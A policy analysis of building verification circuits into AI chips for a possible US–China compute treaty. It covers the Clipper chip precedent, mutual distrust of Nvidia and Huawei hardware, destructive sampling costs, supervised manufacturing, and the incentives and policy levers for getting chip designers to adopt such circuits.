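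Estimates of engineering costs leave out this kind of loss. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia's data-center business brings in about $430 billion a year. If distrust of a verification circuit reduced those sales by 1%, Nvidia would lose $4.3 billion a year, ten times the deliberately high estimate of $430 million for designing the circuit. Even a bill proposing such a circuit can start to create suspicion, as the Chinese regulator's statement showed.

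### The Clipper chip

Reber's blog post compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency developed the chip to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators listen to them. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government split a copy of that key between two agencies. An investigator with legal authority could get both parts and decrypt the calls.

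Use of Clipper was voluntary, and the government hoped that its own purchases would help make the chip a standard. AT&T sold a phone device that contained it, but the Justice Department was the only significant buyer. Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and many technology companies opposed the plan. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders couldn't check it properly. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap, and anyone could get encryption software without a government key.

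In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the government's access. Each encrypted conversation began with a block of data that investigators needed to identify the chip and recover the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, so a random fake would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user who kept trying could keep the full encryption while giving investigators a useless block. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

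Verification circuits could have a similar weakness if an owner found a way to disable the checks while keeping the computing power. Foreign buyers also suspected that both Clipper and the H20 served the US government.

The comparison fails in other ways. Clipper gave the government access to private conversations, whereas a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. People who disliked Clipper could use software instead, which isn't possible with an AI chip. Under a treaty, both governments would also gain the ability to check each other. The comparison works best for a chip that needs one government's permission to keep running.

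### Why each side doubts the other's chips

In a treaty, one government would need to believe reports from chips that the other government controls. The monitored government would want to be sure that the same chips weren't spying on it. The doubts depend on who designed a chip and who owns it:

| Chips | Main Chinese concern | Main US concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | Hidden tracking, spying or shutdown | Tampering by the owner |
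| Nvidia chips in the United States | False reports that hide violations | Theft of secrets through the verification system |
| Huawei chips in China | Theft of secrets through the verification system | False reports that hide violations |

Most chip security depends on at least one of the companies involved being honest. A bank that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider trusts Nvidia, even if it distrusts the provider. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data center and the user all cooperate to deceive an inspector because their government tells them to.

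Huawei has built or announced its own form of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues, so its chips may already be able to sign statements about what they are running. But if Huawei issues the certificates, it could give a valid certificate to a rigged chip. An American inspector could then confirm that the signature was correct but not that the statement was true. China would have the same problem with Nvidia, and would also worry about TSMC, which has stopped filling some Chinese orders to comply with US rules.

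A government could also exploit an accidental flaw, without asking a company to plant one. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Baker and colleagues think security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

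### Open, shared and duplicated designs

To help rival countries trust a flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* starting with an existing open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which experts from both sides could study. This would be quick, but reviewers can miss a well-hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards.

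The countries could instead design a new system together and require a reason for every choice. If American engineers proposed an odd-looking component, Chinese engineers could ask why a simpler one wouldn't work. Aarne and Petrie think this scrutiny matters most for the protective enclosure. Engineers can mathematically prove some properties of a processor, but not that an enclosure will resist every physical attack.

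If the countries can't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All the data would pass through both, and the system would accept a result only if the two agreed. An attacker would have to compromise both processors to falsify a report. Other countries could trust the system as long as they didn't think the US and China were secretly working together.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. In the earlier example, one unit cost about $550 per chip, excluding delay. Two would cost about $1,100, or 3.7% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

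One option that Aarne and Petrie describe is to lock the chip when the two processors disagree. Duplication would then create a new risk, because either country could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give the wrong answer. For verification alone, recording the disagreement and sending an inspector would be safer. The countries would still need an enclosure that both trust, to protect the circuit that compares the two results. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one country's enclosure inside the other's.

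Firmware needs similar treatment, because a company that can sign updates alone could undo everything the reviewers approved. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's usual signing key. The treaty partners could then require two signatures for each update, which Caliptra supports.

### Comparing a chip with its published design

An open design helps only if the factory actually used it. Laboratories already take chips apart to investigate failures and patent disputes, and inspectors could use the same methods:

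1. They choose a finished chip and remove its layers one at a time.
2. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
3. Software reconstructs the wiring from the images and compares it with the layout that the designer submitted.
4. Engineers check that this layout carries out the published design and contains nothing extra.

The last step is particularly difficult. Engineers publish a design as code, and software turns that code into a layout with billions of tiny shapes. Inspectors could run the software again and compare the results, but it may produce a different layout each time. Baker and colleagues note that running it on a single modern design can also take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

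The work could also be slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that laboratories can scan all the layers at once. At $30,000 per chip, the copies needed for a 100-layer chip would cost $3 million.

Inspectors could save effort by scanning only the security circuit. They would still have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip, because an exact copy of an approved circuit could be a decoy that the chip never uses. They would also need to read the chip's permanent startup code. That code computes fingerprints of the other firmware, so a malicious version could report the fingerprint of an approved program while running a different one.

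### How many chips to sample

Scanning destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. If a share *q* of the chips has been altered and inspectors scan *n* chips at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is

(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 misses all of them with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Detecting smaller violations requires much larger samples. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to scan to keep that probability at about 5%, and what the destroyed chips would cost at $30,000 each.

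| Share of chips altered | Chips to scan | Value of destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $900 million |

The formula assumes that a scan always reveals an alteration. If a scan succeeds only half the time, inspectors who sample 300 chips will miss a violation in which 1% of chips are altered about 22% of the time. The sample also has to be random, because a factory that knew which chips the inspectors would take could give them unaltered ones.

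Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000, with detailed imaging for only some of those. If inspectors imaged the whole sample, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. Hiding a large training run would take thousands of altered devices, so sampling could work well against it. Sampling would do almost nothing to stop someone from stealing a model, because that might take only one altered device, which inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of selecting.

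Sampling helps detect a factory that alters some of its chips. If the designer has put the same hidden feature in every chip, the first one inspectors open will contain it, but they still have to recognize it, and scanning another 299 copies won't help much with that.

### Supervising production together

The two sides could also watch the devices being made. Aarne and Petrie describe a factory for guarantee processors that would have cameras and a representative from each bloc always on site. Machines would be locked to the approved design, and the international body running the system would have to authorize any change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor.

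Random assignment would make cheating harder. The supervisors would send processors from each production line to randomly chosen test sites, then distribute the finished devices randomly among customers. An attacker who altered one batch couldn't be sure a particular data center would receive it. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version would make production a less attractive target than the devices already in use.

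No one has tried having foreign inspectors supervise the manufacture of AI hardware. Supervision would be easiest for a separate guarantee processor, because an older factory could make it without exposing the AI chip's secrets. For a circuit built into Nvidia's main die, the inspectors would have to work inside TSMC's leading fabs in Taiwan, where Chinese inspectors would be especially hard to accept. For Huawei's chips, American inspectors would have to work inside SMIC, where they could learn which restricted equipment it uses and how well its processes work. The US could use that information to tighten its export controls.

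### Unsolved problems and separate devices

Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Aarne and Petrie about trusting the AI chip itself. Besides the unsolved problem of matching a scan to a design, they say the field still lacks thoroughly tested open designs for the security circuits. Leading companies would also have to adopt those designs, they say. Most of the research problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025. Aarne and Petrie think countries could probably reach very high assurance given enough time. But they expect early enclosures to need regular inspections, and they leave the technical details of the two-processor system for later work.

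Baker and colleagues' main argument for separate devices is that a network tap or power sensor is built only for verification, so its makers can put security first. The designer of an AI chip that verifies its own work also wants the chip to be fast and on sale soon, and thorough security testing can get in the way of both.

Sampling is also cheaper for such devices. If one costs $100, destroying 3,000 of them costs $300,000 instead of $90 million.

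The monitored country would still worry that the device might be used to steal its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest physically limiting how much data it can send, but acknowledge that hackers have broken dedicated security chips before. Because measurements from outside the chip are imprecise, they think separate devices are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of hidden computing may be tolerable. As AI methods improve, people will be able to do more with the same amount of computing, so small measurement errors will matter more.

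### How much China produces

There seems to be no reliable public count of all the AI chips China makes. The best recent figure is Voronoi's estimate that Huawei shipped computing power equal to 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. That was about 3% of the total for the five large designers and less than a twentieth of Nvidia's share. At that rate, the annual total would be about 530,000 H100 equivalents, not counting other Chinese designers.

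Output has probably grown since then. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the fall of 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, cites a projection that Huawei will have about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Both claims are about shares of a market that Beijing has partly closed to Nvidia, so neither measures how much computing power China produces.

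Huawei's Chinese rivals are growing from a small base. Hart reports that revenue at one of them, the chip designer Biren, rose nearly 2,000% in the first half of 2026, to $183.9 million. Nvidia's data-center business takes in that much in less than four hours. Hart also puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60–70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running language models, and at about a seventh of the speed of the much newer B300 in a low-precision number format.

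Verification by the other four large designers would therefore miss little of the world's new computing power, but much of what China is adding at home, the part an American treaty negotiator would care about most. Even Huawei's output from that one quarter could matter, because 132,000 H100 equivalents running at 40% of their top speed would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks.

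If Nvidia agreed to build verification into its chips, that would still cover much of the computing that Chinese companies use today. Every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's restricted Grace Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Some of that training may have happened in data centers outside China. If Beijing keeps favoring domestic chips, Nvidia's agreement will cover less of China's computing each year.

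A treaty would need Huawei to include a verification circuit in its chips and SMIC to let others check that it had manufactured the approved design. In practice, both companies would need the Chinese government's permission to give Americans the information needed for these checks. Other Chinese chip designers would also have to take part, because companies could otherwise avoid the checks by buying from them.

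Huawei is also developing its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Inspectors could then no longer estimate its chip production by asking SK hynix, Samsung and Micron how much memory they had sold. They would need Huawei's own memory records and a way to check them.

Huawei plans to launch its next two AI chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Huawei's design schedule is similar to Nvidia's, it is too late to add a new circuit to either chip. Any agreement covering them would have to use inspectors, attached devices or the chips' existing security features.

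## Ways to obtain the chip companies' agreement

A chip designer has commercial reasons to refuse a verification circuit, since the circuit costs money and customers may prefer a rival's chip without it. Research grants and shared designs can lower the cost. The designer will still worry about losing customers unless a rule also requires its rivals to add the circuit, or buyers want it.

### Why neither designer moves first

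In an invented example, two chip designers, A and B, each earn 100. Adding verification costs a designer 2. If only one adds it, that designer also loses 10 in sales to the other.

| | B leaves it out | B adds it |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves it out | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 110, B earns 88 |
| A adds it | A earns 88, B earns 110 | A earns 98, B earns 98 |

Whatever B does, A earns 12 more by leaving the circuit out. B is in the same position, so neither adds it.

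A promise between the two chip designers to add verification at the same time wouldn't help much. Each would earn 98 if both kept the promise, less than they earn now, and either could earn 110 by breaking it. Most of the benefit of verification goes to governments and the public, so the pressure to add it has to come from outside the industry.

If a government bans chips without the circuit, both designers will add it and earn 98, and a payment of 2 to each would fully compensate them. Without the ban, the government would have to pay each designer more than 12, because the payment would also have to outweigh the sales at stake.

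Buyers can change the outcome too. If they pay a designer 15 extra for having the circuit, A earns 103 by adding it alone. B then earns 113 by adding it too and 110 by staying out, so both add it. Buyers may not have to pay more if they instead move 10 in sales to whichever designer has the circuit. A then earns 108 by adding it alone, and B falls to 90 but can get back to 98 by adding it as well.

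The cost of 2 is close to the figure in the earlier worked example, where verification without a delay cost about 1.8% of a chip's price. The loss of 10 is only a guess. Nvidia would probably lose a smaller share of its sales than AMD would, because many customers depend on its software. Rivals also can't win many orders away from Nvidia while TSMC's packaging lines are full, so moving first costs less during a chip shortage.

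### How many designers matter

Epoch AI tracks sales of leading AI chips from six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and China's Cambricon. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models. It developed the chip with Broadcom and plans several more generations, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres*. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry, also lists designs from Microsoft, Meta, Intel and ByteDance. That makes 11 designers, not counting smaller ones such as Biren.

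Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, supply most of the AI computing power. In late 2025, they shipped about 97% of the five largest designers' total. The US government alone could therefore bind all four.

Companies that design chips for their own use have different incentives. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs. Google doesn't lose a sale by adding a circuit to a TPU it will use itself. In the example, it would pay the 2 but avoid most of the loss of 10. But Google would also be the company being inspected, which gives it a different reason to refuse.

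This advantage is shrinking as in-house chips reach outside customers. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to companies such as Anthropic, and クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon are making their chips more widely available. As Google and Amazon compete more with Nvidia for customers, they have to worry more about adding a feature that Nvidia's chips lack.

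Working through Broadcom and Marvell could make the number of chip designers easier to manage. For example, Google plans the overall architecture of a TPU, while Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the order with TSMC. *The Machine Behind AI* puts Broadcom's share of the custom AI chip market at about 70% and Marvell's at about 25%. If both companies had a tested verification block ready, their customers could add it with much less work, but those customers would still have to ask for it.

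New designers can also appear quickly, so a rule that named today's designers could soon be out of date. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reports that Jalapeño took nine months to develop, half the shortest general industry estimate. A short design cycle might let a new circuit reach OpenAI's chips before it reaches Nvidia's, but it also leaves less time to test the circuit's security.

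Voluntary agreement gets harder as the number of designers grows. Suppose the example had five designers, and each one that added the circuit lost 10 to rivals without it. If four added it, the fifth would earn 140. Unanimous agreement, which a legal requirement doesn't need, is also unlikely even if each designer is fairly willing. If each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree 33% of the time, and all 11 would agree 9% of the time.

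### What governments and buyers can offer

The table compares seven ways to get designers to add verification.

| Instrument | What the designer gains | Whom it binds | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate covering a whole market | No payment, but its rivals face the same rule | Every company that supplies or uses AI chips there | Not for new circuits; Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips |
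| Looser export rules | Sales that it could not otherwise make | Designers that want those sales | The US has tried it with other conditions |
| Government purchasing | Orders | Designers that want those orders | Yes, unsuccessfully, with the Clipper chip |
| Public research money | Lower development costs | Nobody, apart from the terms of a grant | Yes, on a small scale |
| Defense Production Act | Payment under a government contract | Companies under US jurisdiction | No known case for chip features |
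| Shared industry standard | Lower design costs | Companies that adopt it | Yes, with Caliptra |
| Demand from AI companies | More orders or higher prices | Suppliers that want their business | Yes, for confidential computing |

### A mandate for a whole market

A mandate is the only one of these instruments that could bind every designer in a market without paying them. It would have to cover chips used in the United States as well as those sold there, because a rule limited to sales would miss the TPUs that Google uses in its own data centers.

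The rule could still be narrow, because data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards too.

It would be more practical for governments to publish an open design, or to specify a test and let each company decide how to pass it, than to tell every company to copy Nvidia's security features. Aarne and Petrie point out that a manufacturer may have built such features tightly into its proprietary processors, which would make them hard for other companies to reproduce.

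The European Union could act without waiting for the US. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests that the EU could require high-risk AI systems operating in its economy to run on verifiable hardware. American AI companies would have to comply to keep their European customers. But unless the rule also covered training, a company could serve those customers from a few compliant data centers and train its models elsewhere. The essay puts the chance that the EU will adopt such a requirement before 2029 at 25%, counting requirements that firmware alone could meet, and describes this estimate as largely intuitive.

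### Export relief as a reward

Export relief could be worth far more to Nvidia than the circuit costs. Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At its average margin, those sales would yield about $1.8 billion in gross profit, more than four times the deliberately high estimate of $430 million for designing the circuit.

The US has already offered to allow chip sales to China in return for safeguards. Under the January 2026 rule for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, exporters had to arrange independent testing in the US to confirm each chip's performance, according to the law firm Finnegan. They also had to check their customers, certify that enough chips remained for American buyers and keep shipments to China and Macau under a 50% cap. None of these conditions required a new circuit, but the government could add a condition that does.

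The reward is worthless if the buyer's government refuses the chips. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. China later let in some of the chips but withheld permission for many more. It would have even more reason to reject a chip with American verification hardware. Buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf are more promising for this kind of deal because their governments might be less suspicious.

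A designer must also believe that the reward will last. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that let approved companies build data centers in specified places without further authorization, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Four months later, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that this left a gap in US controls for about a year. One supply-chain source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips passed through it.

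Nvidia has little reason to spend years on a circuit to win an exemption from a rule that the government may drop before the circuit is ready. An exemption written into law would be harder to withdraw, but it would be worth little unless officials enforced the restrictions on unverifiable chips.

### Purchasing and compulsion

Government orders are small beside Nvidia's sales. In June 2026 the British government announced £150 million to buy chips for running AI models and another £250 million for more specialized chips, according to ITPro's *UK's AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry*. Nvidia's data-center business takes in about that much in half a day. If Britain made verification a condition of such orders, Nvidia could easily turn them down.

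The UK government says its spending on specialized chips should help the strongest designs reach the market, and a separate £120 million program will help British companies design and test new ones. Governments could use purchases like these to get a verifiable chip into service and show larger designers that it works. But these purchases may not create wider demand, since government orders for the Clipper chip never made it popular with anyone else.

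The US Defense Production Act gives the president a way to force companies to cooperate. The president can control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts considered necessary for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes these powers in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, where she considers whether the government could take over advanced AI development. She notes that lawyers dispute how far the powers reach without approval from Congress or the courts.

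In 2020 the government used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. Ordering Nvidia to design a verifiable chip for government data centers would be fairly similar. Requiring Nvidia to put the verification circuit in every chip it sells to private customers would be a much larger step, and Nvidia would probably challenge it in court.

A later president could also cancel the order before Nvidia has complied, since Nvidia may need more than two years just to get a new circuit into a chip. The 2023 executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs lasted about 15 months before the next president revoked it.

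### Shared standards and protection against theft

A shared standard lowers the cost of the circuit but doesn't stop customers from switching to a chip without it. In the example, reducing the cost from 2 to 1 would still leave a designer 11 better off without verification. Caliptra had a better chance because Microsoft and Google wanted a common root of trust and could buy from other suppliers. Competition law might also prevent designers from agreeing to refuse customers who want chips without the circuit.

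AI companies have their own reason to want secure chips, because they spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that someone can steal by copying files. Longview Philanthropy, which funds research on hardware verification, says AI companies are increasingly interested in hardware security and are hiring people to work on it. Encryption between chips, attestation and tamper-resistant enclosures would help protect a model, and a treaty inspector could use them too.

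In an essay by one of the people behind flexHEG, the Washington think tank IFP argues that verification could also help AI companies win customers. The essay compares the AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when sellers couldn't prove to buyers how far a car had traveled. A company that could prove which model it was running, or that the model had passed a safety test, might sell more to banks and hospitals.

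*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that chip companies would probably have invested more in tamper protection already if customers wanted it badly enough. The paper gives a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% if governments do nothing to encourage it.

AI companies also have limited buying power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The five largest owners of AI computing power hold most of the world's total, so they have much more influence. If they told Nvidia they would buy only chips with a certain feature, Nvidia would have a strong reason to add it.

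AI companies are most likely to ask for features that protect their models from theft. A circuit that reports the size of a training run to a government would not do that, and some AI companies may oppose it because it makes them more accountable. AI companies could pay for the key store and the encryption through what they spend on chips, leaving governments to pay for or require the parts that measure how a chip is used.

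### The money committed so far

In 2024 three philanthropic funders set aside about $4.1 million for flexHEG research, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million, and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recommended grants were $1.34 million for two projects at the hardware company Earendil and $1.23 million for Amodo Design. Tallinn also gave $500,000 to Saturn Data for prototypes, according to the Longterm Wiki.

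Other sources have offered more money since then, but not necessarily for new silicon:

- Longview planned in 2025 to distribute $2 million to $10 million for hardware verification. It gave priority to firmware and retrofits because it wanted designs that people could use within one to five years.
- Lucid Computing, a company with 15 employees, raised $13 million in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). It sells cryptographic evidence of where an AI model ran.
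- The British agency ARIA commissioned the 2025 flexHEG reports, and two of its staff helped write *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program now concentrates on using AI for cyber defense, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, so that sum shouldn't count as chip funding.

The 2024 round is about 1% of the $400 million or more it costs to design a leading-edge chip. Even with the Saturn Data grant, Longview's planned maximum and Lucid's investment, the total is about $28 million, or 7% of that cost.

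However, a funder doesn't have to pay for a whole chip. The total is more than the $5 million to $20 million that Petrie and Aarne estimated for designing a guarantee processor, and within their range of $10 million to $100 million for a program to build a working flexHEG. But the money is spread over many projects, and Lucid's investors expect a commercial product. IFP proposes a single public program, costing about $30 million over three years, that would produce a mature prototype and an open specification for industry to develop further.

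According to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, Britain awarded almost £15 million to three companies to develop commercial chips with CHERI, a security technology that limits which parts of memory each piece of software can reach. One of the companies, EnSilica, is making a small controller for vehicles and industrial machines. Similar grants could pay for a guarantee processor on a network card, but they could not persuade Nvidia to risk its release schedule, because a delay would cost it far more than $15 million or even $30 million.

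### Objections to a mandate

**Buyers could switch to foreign chips.** If American chips had to contain a circuit that foreign customers distrusted, some might buy from Huawei instead. Even a 1% fall in Nvidia's data-center sales would cost it far more than designing the circuit. The best reply is that these customers have few alternatives. Even if Huawei had exported every chip it shipped in the last quarter of 2025, it could have replaced less than 5% of the computing power Nvidia supplied. This reply will weaken as Chinese production grows, so a mandate would eventually need China's participation or some benefit for foreign buyers, such as easier export licensing.

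**A mandate could entrench Nvidia.** A fixed design cost falls hardest on small companies. If every designer had to spend $20 million on its own guarantee processor, Nvidia would pay $4 per chip on sales of five million, while a company that sold 100,000 would pay $200. Governments could reduce this gap by funding an open design and helping small companies connect it to their chips. Paying ten small companies $20 million each would cost $200 million, less than the usual estimates for designing one leading-edge chip. Exempting small designers would be riskier, because 100,000 powerful chips are enough for a very large training run.

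**Governments could abuse the circuit.** O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could help governments spy on citizens and suppress legitimate activity. A government that could switch off chips might use that power against political opponents or foreign companies. Limits on what officials may ask for would help, but a later government could repeal them.

Technical limits offer better protection. The chip can check a rule locally and report only whether its owner complied, without revealing the model or the data. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers to agree to any change in the rules, and making some basic rules permanent, like a bill of rights. The approvers protect the owner only if they are independent enough to refuse a government's demand.

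A designer could also connect the verification unit so that it can read data but cannot slow or stop the chip. New firmware could not turn such a unit into a kill switch, whoever signed it. The unit could still leak information, so its outgoing messages would need strict limits. Because the unit could not enforce a license, a government that caught a violation would have to respond with inspections, sanctions or a court order.
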